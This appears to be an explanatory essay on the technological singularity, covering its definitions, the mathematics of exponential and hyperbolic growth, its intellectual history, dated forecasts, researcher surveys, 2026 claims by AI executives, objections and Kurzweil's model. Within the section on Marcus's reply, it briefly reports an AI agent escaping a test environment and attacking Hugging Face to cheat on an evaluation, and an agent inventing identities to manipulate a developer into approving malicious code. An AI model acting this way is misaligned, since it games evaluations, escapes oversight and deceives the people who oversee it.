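# The technological singularity: what the idea means, where it came from, and whether money, attention and talent are bringing it about

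## What the singularity means and how the argument runs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes so fast that earlier ways of understanding and predicting human affairs fail. In most accounts, machines bring it about, because once computers do the work of scientists and engineers better than people can, they also design better computers. The statistician I. J. Good described this runaway process in 1965, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later named the event after the mathematical term for a point where a formula stops giving a finite value. More recently, some people have argued that the money, public attention and talent behind AI today each attract more of the others, and that together they are hastening the singularity. Whether that could be true depends a good deal on which definition of the singularity they use.

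### Three senses of the word

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature and found three main groups among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had drawn the same division in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which separated each school of thought's core claim from a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

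The school of accelerating change holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the future will bring more change than we would expect from the recent past. The strong form of this view holds that progress follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when a given invention will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the school's best-known advocate.

Vinge's "event horizon" is the idea that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and that a world with smarter minds in it will differ in kind from this one. The strong version of the claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart. For example, someone would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

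Good's idea, which Yudkowsky shares, is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process runs far past human ability before physical limits stop it.

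Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to 2099 and describe life at that date. If machines smarter than people arrive before then, the forecast contradicts the event horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to predict what a superior mind will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because the new minds would not keep to the pace of progress set by humans.

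The same independence holds for evidence. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives an example from computer chess. Players measure skill in Elo points, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. From the 1980s on, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while their computing power grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar rate. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the same record looks exponential when measured in odds. Whether anything is accelerating therefore depends on the measure, which makes it even harder to infer an explosion from a steep chart of computing power.

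The inference also fails in the other direction. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence climbs at a constant speed from far below the human level. For a long time nobody notices much. Then the machines cross the rather narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one, and keep going. People would then share the world with superior minds, as the event horizon requires, even though progress had never sped up. Superior minds also need not make every forecast fail. In a mailing-list debate about Vinge's idea (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney observed that a butterfly understands nothing about people but still avoids them as it avoids any large animal. Its crude prediction of what a butterfly collector will do is correct.

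In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) takes the intelligence explosion as the core meaning of the word. The argument about money, attention and talent must also use this meaning if it is to show more than that things will keep getting faster.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People often use "exponential" loosely when they talk about progress, which hides a distinction that much of the dispute depends on. Let x be the level of technology and dx/dt the speed at which it rises. In exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the level. The simplest case is dx/dt = x, and if x starts at 1, the solution is x = e^t, where e is about 2.718. The level then doubles every 0.69 units of time. It reaches about 22,000 after 10 units and a number with 44 digits after 100, but it is finite at every date. No date on the curve is special, because the percentage growth rate never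 changes.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The simplest case is dx/dt = x². If x again starts at 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. These intervals add up to 1, so x doubles an unlimited number of times before t = 1, where the formula has no finite value.

| Time t | Exponential, dx/dt = x | Hyperbolic, dx/dt = x² |
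|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Most of the difference between the two columns appears late. Halfway to the critical date they differ by only about a fifth, and ordinary measurement error could hide a gap of that size in a quantity as vague as "the level of technology".

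Both equations belong to a family that the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones use in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) to sort out claims about the singularity. The general form is dx/dt = x^(1+φ), where φ (phi) measures how much existing technology helps or hinders the next advance. If φ is above zero, x reaches infinity at the finite date 1/(φx₀^φ), where x₀ is the starting level. With x₀ = 1, that date is 1 when φ = 1, and 10 when φ = 0.1. If φ is zero, growth is exponential and x stays finite at every date. If φ is below zero, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances. With φ = −0.5 and x₀ = 1, the level after 10 units of time is 36, compared with about 22,000 under exponential growth. A modest change in φ, which is hard to measure, can therefore make the difference between explosive growth and a slowdown.

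Aghion, Jones and Jones also distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They read Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045 as Type I and Vinge's as Type II. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that only hyperbolic growth leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense, but people now use the word for almost any rapid take-off of AI.

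A feedback loop does not by itself produce either kind. The basic equations in Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) make the speed of computation proportional to the world's knowledge, and the growth rate of knowledge proportional to the speed of computation. This loop produces only exponential growth. Kurzweil gets faster-than-exponential growth only by adding data showing that the doubling time of computing power fell from three years to one over the twentieth century.

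### What an infinity in a formula means

No physical quantity becomes infinite, and few if any of the writers in Sandberg's survey thought that progress would. The infinity is the point where the model fails. For example, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and that their formula reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

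This is not a good reason to dismiss the singularity, though, because a model can describe a process well for a long time and then stop applying. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggests that a hyperbola might track AI progress closely until progress nears some upper bound and levels off, so that the whole history would look like an S-shaped curve. The significance of that growth would then depend on how high the bound is. Leveling off at twice human ability would be a notable event in economic history, while leveling off at a billion times human ability would be an intelligence explosion in every practical respect. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out a true infinity, and adds that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits on speed and intelligence.

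### Yudkowsky's example of 1996

The best-known illustration of a finite-time infinity is *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a post to a futurists' mailing list. It starts from the rule of thumb that computer power doubles every two years, and argues that each doubling really depends on two years of researchers' *thinking*. If the researchers are computer programs that think at human speed, they double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the new machines, they do another two years of thinking in one calendar year and double the speed again. The next doubling takes six months, then three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so computer power goes to infinity four years after the programs match human researchers. At each doubling, the speed lies on the same hyperbola as in the table, with one unit of time stretched to four years.

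The series must eventually break down. After twenty doublings, the programs think about a million times as fast as people, and two minutes remain before their speed becomes infinite. To keep to the schedule, they must design the next generation of chips, manufacture them and move onto them within 60 seconds. They might be able to do the thinking in that time, but they could not manufacture the chips unless factories had sped up by a similar factor.

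The economist Robin Hanson replied at once on the same list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the claimed doubling with every two years of thinking needed an argument (Hanson, 1996). Yudkowsky's post had also quoted a deeper doubt of Hanson's, that the task might get harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step.

The outcome depends heavily on how much thinking each doubling needs. Suppose every doubling needs 1.5 times as much as the one before. The intervals are then 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to 8 years instead of 4. If every doubling needs exactly twice as much thinking, faster thought and harder problems cancel out, each doubling takes two years, and growth is merely exponential. If the requirement triples each time, the intervals lengthen to 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows down even though the researchers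 keep getting faster.

When the argument resumed in the 1998 debate, Hanson pointed out that the number of people in hardware research had grown for half a century without a matching fall in the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that the example only illustrated positive feedback and was not a plausible scenario, since nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever. He still thought real progress would be faster than in the example, because machines would improve in quality of thought as well as in speed. Chalmers notes that the web essay that spelled out the series has since been labelled "obsolete". It is still a clear statement that an explosion requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last, with the times shrinking quickly enough to have a finite sum.

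### The argument from money, attention and talent

No standard text gives the whole argument. Different writers defend different parts of it, which together make up five premises. Each premise raises an empirical question.

1. Money buys research and compute, that is, the calculation that goes into training, testing and running AI systems. How much progress does an extra dollar buy, and how long can spending go on rising?
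2. Public attention draws money and people into AI. Does it speed the work on balance, or does it also bring enough opposition and wasted effort to slow it?
3. Talent that gathers in a few places turns the money and attention into progress. Do researchers discover more because they work close together, or would the same people have done as well apart?
4. Progress brings in more money, more attention and more talent. Does enough come back to pay for the next and larger round?
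5. The loop grows stronger with each turn until it reaches a transition, meaning an intelligence explosion. Does each turn really come faster than the one before?

Premises 1 to 4 describe a feedback loop, and someone could accept all of them and still reject premise 5. If twice the capability attracts twice the money, and twice the money doubles the speed of progress, the result is exponential growth with no transition, as in Kurzweil's pair of equations. For the loop to strengthen, twice the capability has to more than double the speed of progress.

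Combining several inputs could bring that about. Sandberg reviews an economic model in which the speed of innovation depends on the existing stock of technology, raised to a power θ (theta), and on the capital in research, raised to a power β (beta). With a fixed population, a fixed savings rate and capital that never wears out, the model reaches infinity in finite time whenever θ + β is greater than 1. If both are 0.6, neither is large enough alone to cause an explosion, but their sum of 1.2 is. This is the best theoretical reason to consider money, attention and talent jointly.

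By contrast, finance restrains growth in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), which assumes that outside funding always has a cost and cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the capital a developer already has. Under those conditions, capital grows exponentially at most, however eager investors are. The model still allows capability to blow up for a time if the total feedback from all sources is more than proportional and no limit on supplies, such as chip factories and electric power, prevents it. The acceleration would then have to come from something other than money, and the usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their more capable successors.

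Large numbers alone therefore cannot establish premise 5. Spending that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, but this growth is still exponential because the percentage increase is the same in the last year as in the first.

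## How the idea arose, and who now says it has begun

The claim that knowledge speeds up its own growth is about 150 years older than the electronic computer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made it in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which he wrote in 1793 and 1794 while hiding from the revolutionary government. He argued that people could still master a growing body of knowledge because they also find better ways to classify and teach it, so ordinary students soon grasp what once took a genius to discover. He expected progress to come from new discoveries, better instruments and perhaps improvement in people's natural faculties.

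Mahendra Prasad, writing in *AI Magazine* in 2019, credits Condorcet with the first hypothesis of an intelligence explosion and the first mathematical model of one. Prasad uses the term broadly to mean an acceleration of knowledge that transforms humanity. Condorcet's remark about natural faculties comes close to the idea of a mind that improves itself. But he did not describe a machine that designs a better machine, so he fits better among the forerunners of the accelerating-change school.

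The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the acceleration. In *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he printed privately in 1907, he used the world's coal output as his measure and found that it had grown exponentially, roughly doubling every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Two years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he proposed a faster acceleration, dividing history into phases that each lasted the square root of the number of years in the one before. The Mechanical Phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so an Electric Phase would last about 17 years and an Ethereal Phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He calculated that if the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

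The rule gives different results in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the rule now gives 60 months, or five years, instead of 17 years. Still, Adams had found a form of argument that Yudkowsky would use in 1996, in which the intervals between great changes shrink so fast that a reader can calculate when the series ends.

### Turing, von Neumann and Good

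Unlike Condorcet and Adams, John W. Campbell, later an influential science fiction editor, gave machines the leading role. In his 1932 story *The Last Evolution*, thinking machines under attack from space design successors that surpass them, while humanity dies out.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, presented the idea as a serious prediction. In 1950 he suggested that a machine might help to write its own programs. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control at some stage. But he did not connect this prediction to his 1950 suggestion. He attributed the machines' advantage to long life and conversation, and did not argue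 that they would build better machines.

The first recorded use of "singularity" in this sense is from 1958, in Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his colleague John von Neumann. Von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped to design early computers, had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It looked as if history was heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

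In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a particular kind of singularity, near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so approaches no single one, rather than simply heading for infinity. If von Neumann chose the term with care, he may have been thinking of unpredictability more than of speed, although one paraphrased remark is weak evidence. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes the passage and adds that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the event, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

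In 1965, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the missing step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would be better than people at designing its successors. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

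The word "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that designs better than people do can build a better machine than people could, but the definition does not specify how much better each successor will be or how long the work will take. If the first redesign raised ability by 10 points on some scale, and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20 points. An explosion requires returns that hold up from one generation to the next, and Hanson doubted in 1996 that they would.

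Vinge objected to Good's assumption that people would keep the benefits. He thought the kind of machine Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

### Moravec and Vinge

Good had given no method for estimating when his machine would arrive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based one on computer hardware. He had written about self-improving machines in 1977, and in his 1988 book *Mind Children* he estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion calculations per second. Extending the trend in computing power, he expected a supercomputer with human-level intelligence by 2010. He thought later machines would improve themselves and surpass people. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had written equations in 1985 for a loop in which machines replace scarce researchers.

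Vinge popularized the name in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. Once people created intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history would reach a transition rather like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He made the full case ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, where he listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhuman on their own, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might also become superhuman through very close links with computers or through changes to their biology. He thought the routes through people deserved as much attention as AI, and suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

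Vinge's argument about speed starts from evolution. Animals adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such trials faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left the other animals. Vinge also thought the quality of a mind mattered. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of better quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight. The programs in Yudkowsky's 1996 example are only weakly superhuman, because their thinking gets faster but no better.

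Vinge also thought nobody would stop the process, because each advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This is an early version of the claim that rewards keep drawing effort toward the singularity. Vinge inferred it from the strength of the incentives, and the argument would be weaker if the leading competitors could agree on limits and check that everyone kept to them.

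Unusually for a forecaster, he described what would happen if his prediction failed. He said that if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most people thought, or if machine intelligence was impossible in principle, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that further progress needed. The result has been mixed. The clock speeds of individual processors stopped climbing in about 2005, but chipmakers kept adding processors that work side by side, and neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, run very well on such hardware.

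The 1993 paper spread widely online. Kurzweil's 2005 book then brought the idea to general readers, along with a theory of why technologies accelerate. From 2006 to 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded, held an annual Singularity Summit.

### How the dated forecasts have fared

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | Thought reaches its limit in 1921, or in about 2025 | Neither date came true |
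| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level intelligence in a supercomputer by 2010 | The hardware arrived, the intelligence did not |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | Right about 2005, otherwise open |
| Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, far beyond it by 2050 | Open |
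| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity by 2045 | Open |

Moravec's first forecast is the most instructive of those that failed. The fastest supercomputers passed ten trillion calculations per second soon after 2000, well ahead of his date, but nothing resembling a human mind ran on them. He was right about the hardware, but nobody yet knew how to write the software. Vinge had expected the software to arrive after the hardware, following many false starts.

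The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the last thirty years, so Vinge named calendar dates that readers could check. The abstract of his paper makes a stronger prediction than the body, saying that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", which meant by 2023. In 2024, Kurzweil repeated both of his own predicted dates. The date when von Foerster's curve predicted infinite world population has passed without that happening.

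The open forecasts look much less extravagant than they did ten years ago. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said at the *NDTV World Summit* in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. Turner added that some models already perform at a superhuman level in particular fields but struggle with tasks that people find easy. Vinge and Kurzweil did not say how to judge a machine with such uneven abilities. Vinge could be called right already if only the best abilities count, but his forecast may still be unmet in 2030 if the weakest must catch up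 too.

### What surveys of researchers have found

Individual forecasters are self-selected, and people who expect a singularity are more likely to write books about it. Surveys of researchers reduce this bias but do not remove it, because researchers can choose whether to reply.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by some date between 2040 and 2050. The median estimate was a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. So most respondents expected machines to surpass people eventually, but few expected it to happen abruptly.

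A survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017 asked more directly about Good's intelligence explosion. Researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine learning conferences were asked to judge the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technical progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought it "quite likely" that the argument was broadly correct, 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". Half therefore gave the argument at least about an even chance of being correct and half thought it unlikely, even though it assumed that machines could do the research.

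In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the same question had produced a year before. But when the team asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and that their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

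In September 2025 the research firm AIMultiple reviewed 15 years of such surveys and reported that current ones pointed to human-level AI in about 2040. All these surveys predate the mathematical results of 2026, and none asked for the date of a singularity. In April 2026 the investor Nat Friedman, who works at Meta, said in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* that even the most pessimistic people in the field expect the great change within 15 or 20 years. This is one insider's impression, and he may hear less from the doubters.

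### The announcements of 2026

Vinge predicted that the singularity would loom larger over human affairs as it came nearer, "till the notion becomes a commonplace". In 2026 several heads of AI companies began to say that the singularity had started, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, made the claim in January and repeated it through the year on changing grounds. Fortune (2026) reported that in February he spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity" in reaction to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another. In March, according to the financial site Longport, he said the event has this name because its outcome is so hard to predict, which is the event-horizon sense. Longport also reported that he expected AI to improve itself without human help by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. By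 that forecast, the loop that Good described had not yet closed. On 22 November, he responded to a post about the Riemann hypothesis by saying that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name the model he meant or offer specific evidence.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, approached the claim in steps. In January 2025 he posted "near the singularity; unclear which side". That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he argued that AI had passed the event horizon and that people would experience the change as gradual. On 25 July 2026 he told the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, in which the break is unmistakable. If the transformation can begin while daily life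 still seems normal, each new AI ability can count as another sign of it.

Altman also called the transition part of "one crazy exponential", with no decisive tipping point. On the podcast, however, he called July 2026 "the moment", and nothing on an exponential curve marks out one date in that way. The exponential description fits the accelerating-change sense much better than Good's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the difficulty by preferring the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

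Patrick Collison, cofounder of the payments company Stripe, gave the most exact date. On 30 April he told an audience that the singularity had started on 1 January, and that this was day 120. He and his brother John explained the claim in an August letter to investors announcing Stripe's largest acquisition (Stripe, 2026). They called the word "singularity" fuzzy and set aside the grand prophecies that often come with it. They meant only that they had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the number of firms being created, and had decided to take it seriously.

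This is a modest version of accelerating change that outsiders could check, but it also proves the least, because a jump in the number of new firms might be a single step up, after which growth returns to its old rate. Applications to start businesses in the United States also jumped in 2020, during the pandemic. Stripe's net revenue rose 41% in the first half of 2026, but that does not settle the matter either, because, as Stripe acknowledges in the letter, innovative businesses are more likely to choose it in the first place. Stripe also has an interest in the idea, since most leading AI companies are its customers and the letter presents the singularity as a reason to value staying private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this to mean that any sale of shares to the public remained on indefinite hold.

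The guests at the April event were more open about what they did not know. Friedman agreed that the singularity had begun but called this "the slow part", because people at every lab still have to make decisions, hold meetings and sleep. He expected the explosion itself to come later, when AI systems took over that work and progress sped up sharply. Daniel Gross, who also works at Meta, said that "we don't really know what a singularity is". His closest precedent was China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which brought cheaper production into the world economy on a vast scale. That changed a great deal, but economists could keep using their old models.

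Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, he told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated whether to end the show that way, and that he took "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". As evidence, he said that AI agents and coding tools were starting to work properly and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. On this reading, the singularity is a period that arrives gradually and need not include a point at which forecasts fail.

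Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gave the longest defence of the claim that the singularity has begun. In the Per Jacobsson lecture on 17 October, at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok, he told economists, bankers and policymakers that 2026 had brought convincing evidence of it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, describes the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people struggle to keep up.

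Clark's argument starts from the problem that, for half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers and got less from each of them. He thinks AI can reverse this because it can now do part of the work. In software, Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. In mathematics, he pointed to AI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems of Paul Erdős. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI systems can operate some laboratory equipment remotely. He was most struck that much the same underlying technology did all of this.

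These examples are good evidence that AI contributes to research at the frontier, but they do not measure the speed of science as a whole. Clark said that the pace of progress would rise "in the coming years", so the part of the singularity that matters most by his own definition is still a forecast. He quoted Vinge on greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, but his examples mostly show AI and people driving it together.

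Clark also described a loop in which better AI leads to discoveries, discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and better infrastructure supports more capable AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he presented an extreme scenario, modelled by Anthropic's economists, in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That would be growth of roughly 9% a year, far faster than usual for the country, but a steady 9% is exponential growth rather than the explosion Good described.

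### Marcus's reply and other objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Musk and Altman in July with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that none of the executives had defined the word, so far as he knew, and that hardly anyone had asked them to. He then goes through the usual definitions and argues that the world meets none of them.

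The complaint was mostly fair when he made it, although Musk had roughly explained what he meant in March, as had Hassabis in May. Stripe and Clark have since given their own definitions. But the speakers who explained themselves most clearly chose the weaker meanings. The Collisons' inflection and Hassabis's era could both be real without any machine designing its own successor.

One definition in Marcus's list is technological growth that escapes human control. People had reason to ask in July whether this had happened, because an agent running on two OpenAI models had just broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Marcus replied that someone at OpenAI had launched the test, that the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack, and that people can still switch such systems off. Brian Jackson, a research director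 at Info-Tech Research Group, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had crossed a boundary but were pursuing a task that people had given them and had shown no ability to sustain themselves. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that during a permissive test an Anthropic agent had invented identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code, Axios reported. Such incidents show that control is unreliable, but not that technological growth has become impossible to stop.

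Marcus also considers two other definitions. People have not merged with computers, as Kurzweil expects them to, and Marcus thinks they have not lost the ability to predict the future either. The second definition is hard to judge, because nobody has said how bad forecasts must get to meet it.

Marcus's most concrete test applies Good's standard. Eighteen months earlier, he had made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that listed ten things an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count in July, AI could do no more than two. That count is now out of date, since he made it four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The list was also not quite the right test for an intelligence explosion, because a machine could fail at most of it and still be excellent at designing AI. Marcus does not rule out superintelligence, but he doubts that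 it will come this decade, or that people will ever look back on a single moment as the singularity.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised a similar objection to Musk's claim in November. He asked how superintelligence could have arrived when no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. NDTV also quoted the reply that the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. LeCun has a point against the claim that machines are now better than people at everything, but Good's argument depends on whether they are better at designing machines, not on whether they can drive.

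Others doubt that there is a single level of intelligence for machines to pass. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argued this in their reply to Altman, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes their view that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a reason not to announce a day on which machines overtook us, but it is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, which needs only the abilities used in AI research.

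Bostrom, who helped run the polls of 2012 and 2013, doubts that people would recognize the moment. The Week reports his comparison with someone falling into a black hole, who passes the event horizon without seeing anything change. Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but says that today's systems cannot keep learning as they work, so using one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day on the job. If people would not notice the moment, the fact that life feels normal is evidence neither for nor against Altman's claim.

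Good's loop is easier to look for than a horizon because it runs through specific jobs in specific laboratories. In August 2026, Axios found that people in those laboratories still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, although AI had begun to automate parts of the research between those steps.

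## The view that successful technologies attract ever more resources

Good's intelligence explosion begins only when machines can design better machines, but Ray Kurzweil argues that technology has been speeding up its own development since the first stone tools. In his theory, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, the singularity is a late, steep stretch of the same curve. The theory is also an early form of the argument that money is bringing the singularity about, because his equations include a term for spending.

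### Better tools and more money

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives two reasons why technological progress accelerates. First, people use each generation of tools to make the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers had computers that worked out many of the details. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, and Kurzweil argues that this raises the growth rate itself. His main example in *The Singularity Is Near* is the computer industry, which consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s. By 2005 it had revenues of more than a trillion dollars, and its research budgets had grown accordingly.

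His best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century that shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy at constant prices. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would be a straight line, but the points curve upward. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

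The machines on the chart used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. The trend continued through four changes of technology, so it probably does not depend on any one technology. This is the strongest point in Kurzweil's favor.

Money also helps explain how one technology replaces another. Kurzweil (2020) describes how investors and laboratories start funding a successor while the old method still has years left. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors already had a market in portable radios.

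He does not think that all investment speeds up progress. In the 2005 book he argues that the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000 inflated share prices far beyond any reasonable forecast, while internet use grew smoothly through both the boom and the bust. On this argument, a stock market crash would not refute his theory. But the argument also suggests that a sudden increase in capital may do little for the underlying trend, at least over a few years.

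### The model step by step

The main quantities in Kurzweil's model are V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, the amount spent on computation. The terms c₁ to c₄ are constants.

1. The basic loop between knowledge and computing power is V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially.
2. Spending grows exponentially as well: N = c₃e^(c₄t).
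3. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computation, which is spending times computing power: dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.

In the last equation, the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. If knowledge starts at W₀, the solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]. This is called double exponential growth because the exponent itself contains an exponential.

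The 2001 essay sets up the problem correctly but solves it incorrectly. Its formula simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises by the same amount every year instead of the same percentage. Sandberg repeats that version. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, gives the double exponential.

To see how much the spending term matters, suppose knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously. Funding stays constant in one case and grows by 5% a year in the other.

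| Years | Knowledge, constant funding | Knowledge, growing funding | Doubling time, growing funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.9 years |
| 20 | 7.4 | 31 | 2.5 years |
| 40 | 55 | 354,000 | 11 months |
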